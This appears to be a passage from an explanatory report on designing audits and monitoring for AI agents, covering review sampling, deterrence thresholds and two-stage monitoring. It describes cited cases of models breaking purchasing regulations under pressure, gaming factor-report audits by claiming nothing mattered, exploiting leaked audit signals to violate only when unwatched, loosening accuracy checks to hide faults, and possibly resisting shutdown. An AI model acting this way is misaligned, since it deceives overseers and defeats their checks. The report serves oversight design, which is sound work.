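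Other results do not fit this pattern. In one version, the company's board told staff to minimise costs and to disregard fines if the expected fine was smaller than the saving. With a likely fine of $7,200, that policy favours the certified supplier, but five models still chose one in at most 4% of trials, whatever the fine. In another version, the employee complained that the certified suppliers would deliver too late. With information and the small fine, every model's compliance fell to 9% or less. By contrast, a note that local community groups were criticising companies without certified suppliers produced 94% compliance on average with no penalty, compared with 69% for the regulation alone. The models seem to have treated a fine as only one of several clues to their employer's priorities.

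### A price or a sign of weak enforcement?

Okamoto and colleagues compare their results to Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's study of daycare centres. When the centres introduced a fine for collecting children late, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. On this reading, a model stops treating a rule as an obligation once someone sets a penalty for breaking it.

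However, besides stating the fine, the added text revealed that the company was unlikely to get caught. That alone might make a model comply less, if it would otherwise have acted as though enforcement were normal. No version stated a fine without the odds of an audit, or the odds without a fine, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the fine from the effect of weak enforcement. The comparison is also confounded among the versions that only gave information, because those without a fine said that the legal department wanted staff to be aware of the regulation, and those with a fine did not.

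One test gives weak support to the price explanation. When the researchers changed the word "fine" to "charge", Gemini's compliance under a medium penalty fell from 64% to 28%. But compliance was 60% with "surcharge", which sounds just as much like a price, and 48% with "penalty", which doesn't. Each wording had only 25 trials, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points either way.

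Both explanations lead to the same advice. If the company reviews 1% of tasks, it should not say so in its agents' instructions. It should state the rule as a command and mention enforcement only if enforcement is strong. The advice for contractors is different because they already suspect that audits are rare and may comply more if the company commits to a higher rate.

By contrast, compliance rose sharply when the employee mentioned that another office had just paid a fine for a similar order. With information and the small fine, it rose from 8% to 92% for Grok and from 12% to 80% for Gemini. But the message gave the fine as $4,800, twice the amount in the instructions, and added that the legal department wanted people to keep it in mind. The models may have responded to the larger fine, to the evidence that audits happen, or to the mention of the legal department. The company could still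 easily try adding a short, true account of a recent finding to its agents' instructions, which would partly make up for their lack of memory.

Nobody paid a fine in these simulations, and most of the results come from a single purchase of toner. Most of the models could run on a company's own computers, so the strongest current models may behave differently.

### Incentives in a table and incentives to work out

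The purchasing assistants had only vague descriptions of the audit odds. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on exact payoffs in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. In their game, a model answers a question and then reports, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. An auditor checks a part by changing it several times and counting how often the answer changes. For each part checked, the model loses the square of the gap between its report and the auditor's measurement.

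When an auditor can't check everything, concentrating on the parts of the input that a model reports as important rewards the model for reporting that nothing mattered. Suppose the input has two parts, each of which changes the answer half the time, and the auditor can check one of them with three trials. The measurement varies around 0.5 by chance, with a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 / 3 = 0.083, so a model that accurately reports 0.5 for both parts loses 0.083 on average. A model that reports 0 for both parts is never checked and loses nothing. If the auditor instead picks a part at random, regardless of the report, the accurate model still loses 0.083 on average, but the model that reports 0 loses 0.5² + 0.083 = 0.333.

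A mixed rule can also work, in which the auditor picks a fraction *a* of the checks at random and uses the report to choose the rest. The silent model then loses 0.333 × *a*, so honesty is better than silence when *a* is above 25%. If each part changed the answer nine times out of ten, about 4% would be enough. Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that always maximised its expected score. It reported about 63% of factors truthfully when its own report determined the checks, and about 98% when the auditor picked 10% of the checks at random.

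Five commercial models then chose from a menu of possible reports. When the menu listed each report's expected score, the models nearly always chose the highest-scoring one, which meant hiding everything under the first rule and telling the truth under random checks. When they had only a description of the rule and had to work out its consequences, they chose the truthful report much less often. Over repeated rounds with feedback, their behaviour moved in the predicted direction, but less strongly.

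A model that chooses the highest number in a table may be taking the table as an instruction, so the choice doesn't show that it cares about its score. The weaker response without the table is better evidence about deployment. Announcing a well-designed audit rule may do little if the agents don't work out what it means for them. For the same reason, today's agents may fail to exploit a badly designed rule, but the company can't count on this as models improve. For example, if it reviewed only the tasks its agents flagged as risky, an agent could avoid review by flagging nothing.

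The company can also test how its own agents respond to audit notices. Each week, it could score tasks before work starts and use its 1,000 reviews on the 2,000 highest-scoring ones. It would tell the agents on a random half of those 2,000 tasks that reviewers will examine one such task in two. If the notice has no effect, reviewers will find about 62 violations in each half over ten weeks. If it halves the violations, they will find about 31 in the notified half and 62 in the other, a difference that chance would rarely produce. But the company would review nothing else during those ten weeks.

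### When an agent can see the audit coming

*When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* (Joshua Gans and Richard Holden, 2026) shows that random oversight does not deter a calculating agent that can learn about it before acting.

Suppose an agent has the contractor's payoffs, so its threshold is 10%, and the company reviews slightly more than 10% of tasks. If monitoring software slows down the agent's tools whenever a review is coming, the agent can use this leak to comply on those tasks and violate on all the others. Reviewers would find no violations and might conclude that the policy was working.

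A partial leak also weakens deterrence. If the agent can spot half of the reviews in advance, a 10% review rate leaves about a 5% chance of review on the tasks that look unwatched. To bring that chance back to 10%, the company would have to review about 18% of all tasks. Choosing the sample after the work is finished takes fewer reviews, provided the agent can't alter its logs.

### Whether the law can sanction an agent

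Kolt doubts that the usual legal sanctions would work on AI agents themselves. Agents do not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how fines or prison would deter them. Reputational damage works only on agents that are sensitive to it. Shutting an agent down can be expensive if a business depends on it, and a capable agent might resist.

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, adds that predicting a consequence is different from bearing it. He imagines an agent trying to rescue a failed physics simulation. It may foresee that loosening an accuracy check will hide a fault in the physics, but loosen it anyway so that the simulation finishes. A human scientist who did this would know it could damage their career, but the agent has no career and often no memory of the decision.

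Arbel and colleagues make the best case that AI agents would respond to sanctions. An agent that pursues a goal already adapts to obstacles, for example by moving its work to another computer when the first one is slow. A sanction is another obstacle. It should change the agent's behaviour if the agent knows about it and it makes the goal harder to reach, whether or not the agent has feelings or respects the law. Almost any goal requires computing power and other resources, so the threat of losing them should work on agents with very different aims.

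*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies similar reasoning to an AI that is far more capable than people and gives no weight to human welfare. The AI wants zinc to make paperclips and can either buy it or steal it. Stealing gives the AI its best outcome if people do nothing, and its worst if they respond by cutting its electricity, computing power or internet access. If that threat is credible, the AI buys the zinc. But if a sanction would harm people more than the theft, they will be tempted to let the theft go, and the AI can take advantage of this. The basic game also assumes that people notice every theft. If they notice only some, the AI faces the same choice as the contractor, and the chance of detection has to exceed a threshold to deter theft.

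The sanction also has to fall on whatever has the goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishment will not stop Betty. If each twin is satisfied when either succeeds, the law has to punish both. Copies of an AI model could be like either pair. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of corporation that people own and AIs run. It would hold the money and computing power that its AIs need, so a fine would limit what they could do. This might work for long-running agents with stable goals, but it offers little for an agent that exists for one task and never controls any resources.

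Developers could try to make agents easier to punish, but both Kolt and DeBardeleben warn that this could backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with the person it works for. One that valued its own survival might resist shutdown or hide its faults, which could cancel the benefit of a larger penalty. Raising the loss from 90 to 190 cuts the necessary audit rate from 10% to 5%. But if the larger loss also leads the agent to hide its violations so well that reviewers miss half of them, the necessary rate returns to 10% and the company's records become less reliable.

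*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and others, proposes another approach, which is to make agents follow the law without any threat. Such an agent would comply even when it was certain that nobody would check. GPT-OSS and Qwen 3.5 Flash came close to this in the supplier experiment, where they always obeyed the command, with or without the small fine.

But the employee's complaint about slow delivery reduced compliance to 9% for GPT-OSS and zero for Qwen. These trials gave the regulation only as information, so they did not test whether the models would obey a clear command. When the researchers added an instruction to obey all laws regardless of what the user asked, Qwen returned to 100% under the same time pressure, but GPT-OSS rose only to 45% and three other models still never complied. A company that relies on its agents to obey the law therefore still needs audits to find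 out when they stop doing so.

### What audits achieve without deterrence

In the example from the earlier section on audit rates, about 200 reviews a week deterred contractors from 25 violations and saved 1,250. If the violations come from agents that ignore the threat of audits, the same reviews catch only 2.5 violations and save 125, less than the 200 they cost. Deterrence provides about nine tenths of the benefit in this example.

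The reviews can still be worthwhile if the company acts on the findings. If each finding leads to a correction that prevents just one further violation, the saving doubles to 250. Since the agents share a model, and often the same instructions, one correction may prevent many more. The company can also withdraw a permission, or stop using an agent until its engineers have fixed the problem. Random reviews still measure how common violations are, whether or not the agents know about the reviews.

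Agents that audits don't deter may also have less reason to hide what they do. Okamoto and colleagues classified 6,743 violations and found that the model mentioned the regulation in 96% of them, usually while explaining why it was recommending the cheaper supplier anyway. The company could search its logs for such explanations and send those tasks to reviewers. This would miss the violations in which the model didn't mention the regulation, which made up between 1.6% and 7.4% of each model's violations. Two of the most compliant models had the highest shares, so a model that seldom breaks rules may still be hard to monitor.

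Automatically asking an agent to double-check an action before it takes effect could prevent some violations without using reviewers. When the employee asked the model to double-check its recommendation, many models that had chosen an uncertified supplier switched to a certified one. This worked less well after the employee had pressured the model. Kimi corrected 62% of its violations in the ordinary case, but only 20% of those that followed a reminder about a tight budget.

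Audits can also deter the people and firms behind the agents, who care about money and are still there when the results arrive. If a regulator reviews a random 1% of the company's tasks, it will find about 26 of the 2,600 violations a year. Any one violation is unlikely to be caught, but the company's decisions about its agents affect all of them. If a better permission system costs $100,000 a year and would end the violations, it pays for itself once the fine per detected violation exceeds about $3,850. Kolt also cites an argument that firms that produce AI systems may be very sensitive to reputational damage.

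For this to work, someone has to connect each action to a responsible person or firm. Arbel and colleagues describe how hard this can be when agents from several developers create further agents and pass work among them. The company can at least record which contractor configured each agent, and base that contractor's penalties or future contracts on what reviewers find. Arbel and colleagues also argue that liability for owners will not be enough, because even a careful owner cannot foresee or watch everything an agent does. This is a good reason to limit what agents can do, even if nobody can yet punish the agents themselves.

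DeBardeleben similarly accepts that firms should be liable, but warns that liability will matter only after something has gone wrong unless it produces safeguards before an agent acts. He mainly recommends that the process that proposes an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it. A regulator should also not base its fines entirely on violations that firms find in their own audits, because auditing less would then be a firm's cheapest way to reduce those fines.

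## Dividing a fixed number of reviews

The company in the running example has 1,000 reviews a week for 100,000 tasks. It can plan how to use them in seven steps:

1. Rank the purposes of the reviews.
2. Mark the tasks that are too dangerous to leave to sampling.
3. Sort the other tasks into strata.
4. Set a random floor, which is a minimum selection probability for every task.
5. Assign the remaining reviews by risk score.
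6. Hold some reviews back for new suspicions.
7. Decide in advance what each kind of finding will trigger.

The company sets a minimum number of random reviews before it assigns any by risk score, because a targeted review nearly always looks like the better use of a reviewer's next hour. If the company set the minimum last, it would probably have no reviews left for random ones.

### Purposes and dangerous tasks

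One more review among the 2,000 highest-scoring tasks has a 1 in 80 chance of catching a violation. Among the other 98,000 tasks, the chance is 1 in 3,920, but a review there can find a problem that the score misses. Suppose the company ranks catching violations first, noticing new kinds second, and estimating the total last.

An outside requirement can change this order. Henderson and colleagues note that in 2018 the White House budget office told agencies to produce unbiased estimates of improper payments, with a margin of error of three percentage points or better. This standard would be too loose for the company. A random sample of 200 tasks, all clean, would meet it by putting an upper bound of about 1.5% on the violation rate, which still allows 1,500 violations a week.

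A task is too dangerous for sampling if the company couldn't accept missing a violation. In the section on rare failures, reviewing 600 of the 1,000 tasks with permission to delete customer data left a 40% chance of missing the one that destroyed a database. If that risk is unacceptable, the company should make agents wait for approval before any such deletion rather than review more tasks, because a review after the deletion doesn't bring the data back. If the employee who ordered the task gives the approval, this uses none of the 1,000 reviews. The list of actions that need approval has to stay short, or employees will start approving requests without reading them.

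### Eight hundred reviews and two hundred

The company then sorts the remaining tasks into strata, using only information that contractors and agents can't easily falsify. Two strata, the 2,000 high-scoring tasks and the other 98,000, are enough here. More strata would spread the 200 random reviews too thinly. Ten strata, for example, would get only 20 reviews each.

Say that the company sets aside 200 reviews for the 98,000 lower-scoring tasks, which gives each a selection probability of 0.2%. It spends the other 800 on the high-scoring tasks. It draws these at random instead of taking the top 800, so each of the 2,000 has a 40% chance of review. The expected catch is

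25 × 0.4 + 25 × 0.002 = about 10 violations a week

Using all 1,000 reviews on high-scoring tasks would catch 12.5 violations a week, about 2.5 more than with the floor. That difference may matter less than it seems, because the company's engineers in the section on bank supervision could fix only ten violations a week.

High-scoring tasks have a 40% chance of selection, well above the contractors' deterrence threshold of 10%, but the other tasks have only a 0.2% chance, so the split can deter violations only in the high-scoring tasks. In a normal week, about 200 reviews would be enough to deter violations there, but 800 reviews keep the selection probability above 10% until the number of high-scoring tasks reaches 8,000. If violations come from agents that do not respond to audits, the extra reviews also catch most of them.

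One week of 200 random reviews shows very little. If all are clean, the 95% upper limit is about 1,460 violations among the lower-scoring tasks, although the true number is 25. Eight clean weeks in a row would lower the limit to about 184 a week. A minimum of 200 random reviews a week can reveal a large new problem within a couple of months, but the company shouldn't present clean results as proof that the lower-scoring tasks are safe.

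### A reserve and a plan for findings

New suspicions arise during the week, perhaps from a customer's complaint or an odd entry in a log. The company can keep 100 of the 800 targeted reviews for them. It puts the 800 selected tasks in random order, and reviewers work through the list, dropping some or all of the last 100 tasks if they have new suspicions to follow up. The tasks reviewed from the list are still a random sample, with a selection probability of at least 35%.

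The dropped reviews would have caught 1.25 violations on average, so a suspicion is worth following up if doing so is likely to catch more than that per 100 reviews. Following up violations by copies of the same model should easily exceed that rate, since 19 extra reviews caught about nine more violations in the earlier example. The reserve would cover five such follow-ups. The reserve should not be taken from the 200 random reviews, because some suspicion will always seem more urgent than a random task.

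The company should decide how to respond to findings before it has any, while nobody has a reason to play them down. If reviewers find a violation in a high-scoring task, engineers could undo the damage and reviewers could check the other copies. If the violation is among the 200 random reviews, staff should also search the rest of the lower-scoring tasks for similar violations, since each task in that sample represents about 490 tasks. Each response needs an owner and a deadline, as with bank examiners' findings.

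Some responses can be automatic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This kind of response suits actions that are hard to undo and seldom legitimate, but it would interrupt too much ordinary work if applied to most file deletions.

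### If the main aim is an estimate

An overseer who mainly wants to know how many violations there are should divide the reviews very differently. Jerzy Neyman worked out the best division in 1934. Suppose that a stratum has N tasks and gets n reviews, and that S is the standard deviation of the results within it. Ignoring a small correction for finite strata, the stratum adds N²S²/n to the variance of the estimated total. One more review there reduces the variance by about N²S²/n². The division is best when no transfer between strata would help, so this reduction has to be the same everywhere. That happens when n is proportional to N × S:

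reviews in a stratum = all reviews × (N × S) / (sum of N × S over all strata)

For a yes-or-no result, S is the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the share of violations. In the high-scoring tasks, p is 1.25%, so S is 0.111 and N × S is 222. In the other tasks, p is 0.026%, so S is 0.016, but N is so large that N × S is 1,565. The two products add up to 1,787, so the high-scoring tasks get 1,000 × 222 / 1,787, or 124 reviews, and the others get 876.

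The table compares this division with others. The standard deviation is for one week's estimate of all violations, and the last column gives the 95% limit on violations in the lower-scoring tasks if reviewers find none there.

| Reviews of high-scoring and other tasks | Violations caught a week | Standard deviation of estimate | Weeks needed for a 20% error | Limit after a clean week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
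| 1,000 and 0 | 12.5 | No valid estimate | – | None |
| 800 and 200 | 10 | 111 | 123 | 1,460 |
| 500 and 500 | 6.4 | 70 | 50 | 580 |
| 124 and 876 (Neyman) | 1.8 | 56 | 31 | 330 |
| 20 and 980 (uniform) | 0.5 | 70 | 50 | 300 |

Even Neyman's division takes about seven months to produce a usable estimate of something this rare. An overseer who also wants to catch violations could reasonably choose the equal split, which is as accurate as uniform sampling.

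To use Neyman's formula, the overseer must estimate S before the reviews begin, but a rough guess is enough here. If the company thought that the lower-scoring tasks contained anywhere from 5 to 100 violations, the formula would still assign them between 76% and 93% of the reviews. But the company shouldn't rely only on last month's results, because if reviewers found no violations in a stratum, its estimated S would be zero and the formula would assign it no reviews. The random floor ensures that such a stratum still gets some.

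The formula can also allow for differences in review time. If a review takes four times as long in one stratum as in another, the overseer divides the slower stratum's N × S by two, the square root of four. To estimate money lost instead of violations, he uses the standard deviation of losses as S, which moves reviews towards tasks where a single failure could be very expensive.

### If violators learn the score and move

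Suppose contractors learn how the score works and move all 50 violations into lower-scoring tasks. The 800 targeted reviews then catch nothing, and the 200 random ones catch about one violation every ten weeks. A uniform sample of 1,000 would catch five times as many, but its 1% review rate is still far below the 10% threshold. If violators can move their violations to any task and gain the same amount, no division of 1,000 reviews will deter them.

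Usually, though, some violations are worth more than others. Das and colleagues show that an auditor facing people who will switch to the most profitable lie should set audit rates by what each lie gains. In their model the rate for each kind of claim is

audit rate = (gain − u) / penalty

where u is the profit that a liar can still expect. With the same u for every kind of claim, nobody benefits from switching.

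The contractors' penalty in this formula is the full difference between getting away with a violation and getting caught, which was 100. Suppose that 5,000 tasks offer a gain of 10 and the other 95,000 offer only 0.5. To bring u down to zero, the company must review 10% of the 5,000 tasks and 0.5% of the others, which takes 500 + 475 = 975 reviews. Slightly more reviews would deter every contractor, wherever he moved. The company would choose the 5,000 tasks by what a contractor could gain there, so many of them might have low risk scores.

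If the budget can't bring u down to zero, the auditor can still influence which lie people choose. Das and colleagues construct rules that set audit rates slightly higher for every kind of lie except one, so everyone who still lies chooses that one. The auditor can pick the lie that harms him least. The company could similarly set slightly lower audit rates for violations that are easy to undo. This theoretical result assumes that violators know the audit rates and respond to tiny differences between them, which the evidence from taxpayers makes doubtful.

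### What to publish

The company should tell contractors that it reviews their work and how often, but not how it scores their tasks, because they could use the scoring rule to move violations to tasks that are less likely to be reviewed. Publishing the review rates does little harm as long as contractors don't know which tasks will be selected.

Keeping the rule secret can also deter violations that the company has little chance of catching. Suppose the company announces that it reviews 40% of the tasks it considers high-risk and at least 0.2% of all others. If a contractor can't tell how his task will score but thinks there is more than a one in four chance that it counts as high-risk, he puts his chance of review above 10% and is better off complying. Half of the violations in the example are in high-scoring tasks, so a contractor with accurate beliefs would comply even on tasks that have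 only a 0.2% chance of review.

Secrecy conflicts with the earlier advice to tell contractors when reviewers have looked at their work. Four out of five reviewed tasks have high scores, so a contractor with a list of his reviewed tasks could soon work out what they have in common. The company can instead tell him how many of his tasks it reviewed and describe only the violations. This still reveals something about the score, but much more slowly.

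There are good arguments against secrecy. Contractors can't challenge a rule they can't see, and a secret score can be biased for years without anyone outside noticing. Researchers had to work with the IRS to document the racial disparities in its audits. Honest contractors also lose useful information about which practices the company thinks are risky. Secrets also get out when staff change jobs and contractors talk to each other.

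Most of these objections are arguments for outside scrutiny, which doesn't require publishing the rule while it is in use. The company could let an independent examiner test the score for bias under a confidentiality agreement, and publish the rule after replacing it. It can also publish the features that are hard to fake. The company wants contractors to stop asking for permissions they don't need, and some will if they know that permission to delete files raises a task's score.

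The company also has to keep the scoring rule, and the list of selected tasks, out of any files its agents can read.

### Software first, then people

Many organisations can now have software examine every case and send only the suspicious ones to people. Suppose a monitoring program reads all 100,000 tasks, flags 80% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the clean tasks. It flags about 1,040 tasks, of which 40 are violations. If people review 800 of the flagged tasks, chosen at random, they catch about 31 violations a week, three times as many as with the risk score. The other 200 reviews go to random unflagged tasks, as a check on the program.

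This depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. If the program wrongly flagged 5% of clean tasks, it would raise about 5,040 flags, and 800 reviews would catch only six violations. The risk score alone would catch more. When violations are rare, an organisation choosing between monitors should compare their false alarm rates at least as carefully as their detection rates.

Selecting cases can also reduce the computation the software needs. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) used rules to choose which actions a language model should audit. This method detected 72.8% of harmful runs, with 2.33 audits and 14,600 tokens per run. When the model audited every action, it detected 81.5% but needed 8.15 audits and 47,800 tokens per run.

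Anthropic uses a two-stage system for its own staff's use of its models. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's own document, gives the share of traffic that its monitoring models read:

| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Output of reasoning models in common agent programs | All |
| Consequential tool calls by common coding agents | 25% |
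| Other output of reasoning models that use tools | 5% |
| Other traffic involving tools | 0.2% |
| Everything else | About 0.02% |

A further stage filters out false alarms and sends about 50 agent runs a week to researchers. The rates amount to stratified sampling with a low minimum rate. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended this kind of monitoring to most other internal use of agents on its most advanced models.

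Software sometimes has to do both stages because the first flags too many records for people to review. When Anthropic searched its records for cases in which models had reached the internet without permission, a first scan covered about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%). Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken the reviewers in the running example about 177 years at 1,000 a week.

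### Signs of a failing programme

With the 800 and 200 split, the company expects to find about ten violations a week. If violations are independent, it will find four or fewer in about 3% of weeks by chance, so one such week is weak evidence of a change, but several in a row need an explanation. Contractors may have started to comply, they may have moved their violations to lower-scoring tasks, or reviewers may have become careless. The company can test the reviewers by planting known violations in the queue. The 200 random reviews are too few to show whether violations have moved, because even if all 50 were now in lower-scoring tasks, reviewers would find only about one every ten weeks.

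The company can check whether contractors are adjusting their tasks to stay below the cutoff for the high-scoring group by looking at the scores, which it has for every task without reviewing any. Suppose about 100 tasks a week normally score in a narrow band just below the cutoff, and the number rises to 140. Chance would very rarely produce such a rise, so contractors are probably adjusting their tasks. Moving the cutoff helps only until they find the new one, so it is better not to have a sharp cutoff. Henderson and colleagues use a formula in which the weight given to a tax return rises smoothly with its predicted adjustment, and one setting controls how steeply.

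Violations among the random reviews are a more direct sign that the score is missing something. The company can expect to find one about every 20 weeks. Two within four weeks would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, and would suggest roughly 245 violations a week among tasks that the score ranked low. If that happens, the company should look for what the two have in common and move reviews to similar tasks, without waiting for a more precise estimate.

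A growing list of open findings means the programme is finding problems faster than the organisation can fix them. Anthropic had this problem in spring 2026 while checking the environments in which it trains its models. People had to judge each environment that its software flagged, and faults appeared faster than staff could filter out or fix them. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems and returned those to use only after fixing them.

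Reviewers under this kind of pressure may also dismiss findings to clear the list. Anthropic found that people had wrongly dismissed some flagged environments as false alarms, which kept flawed ones in training for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. The company can check for this by giving a second reviewer a random sample of dismissed flags each week, without showing him the first reviewer's decision.
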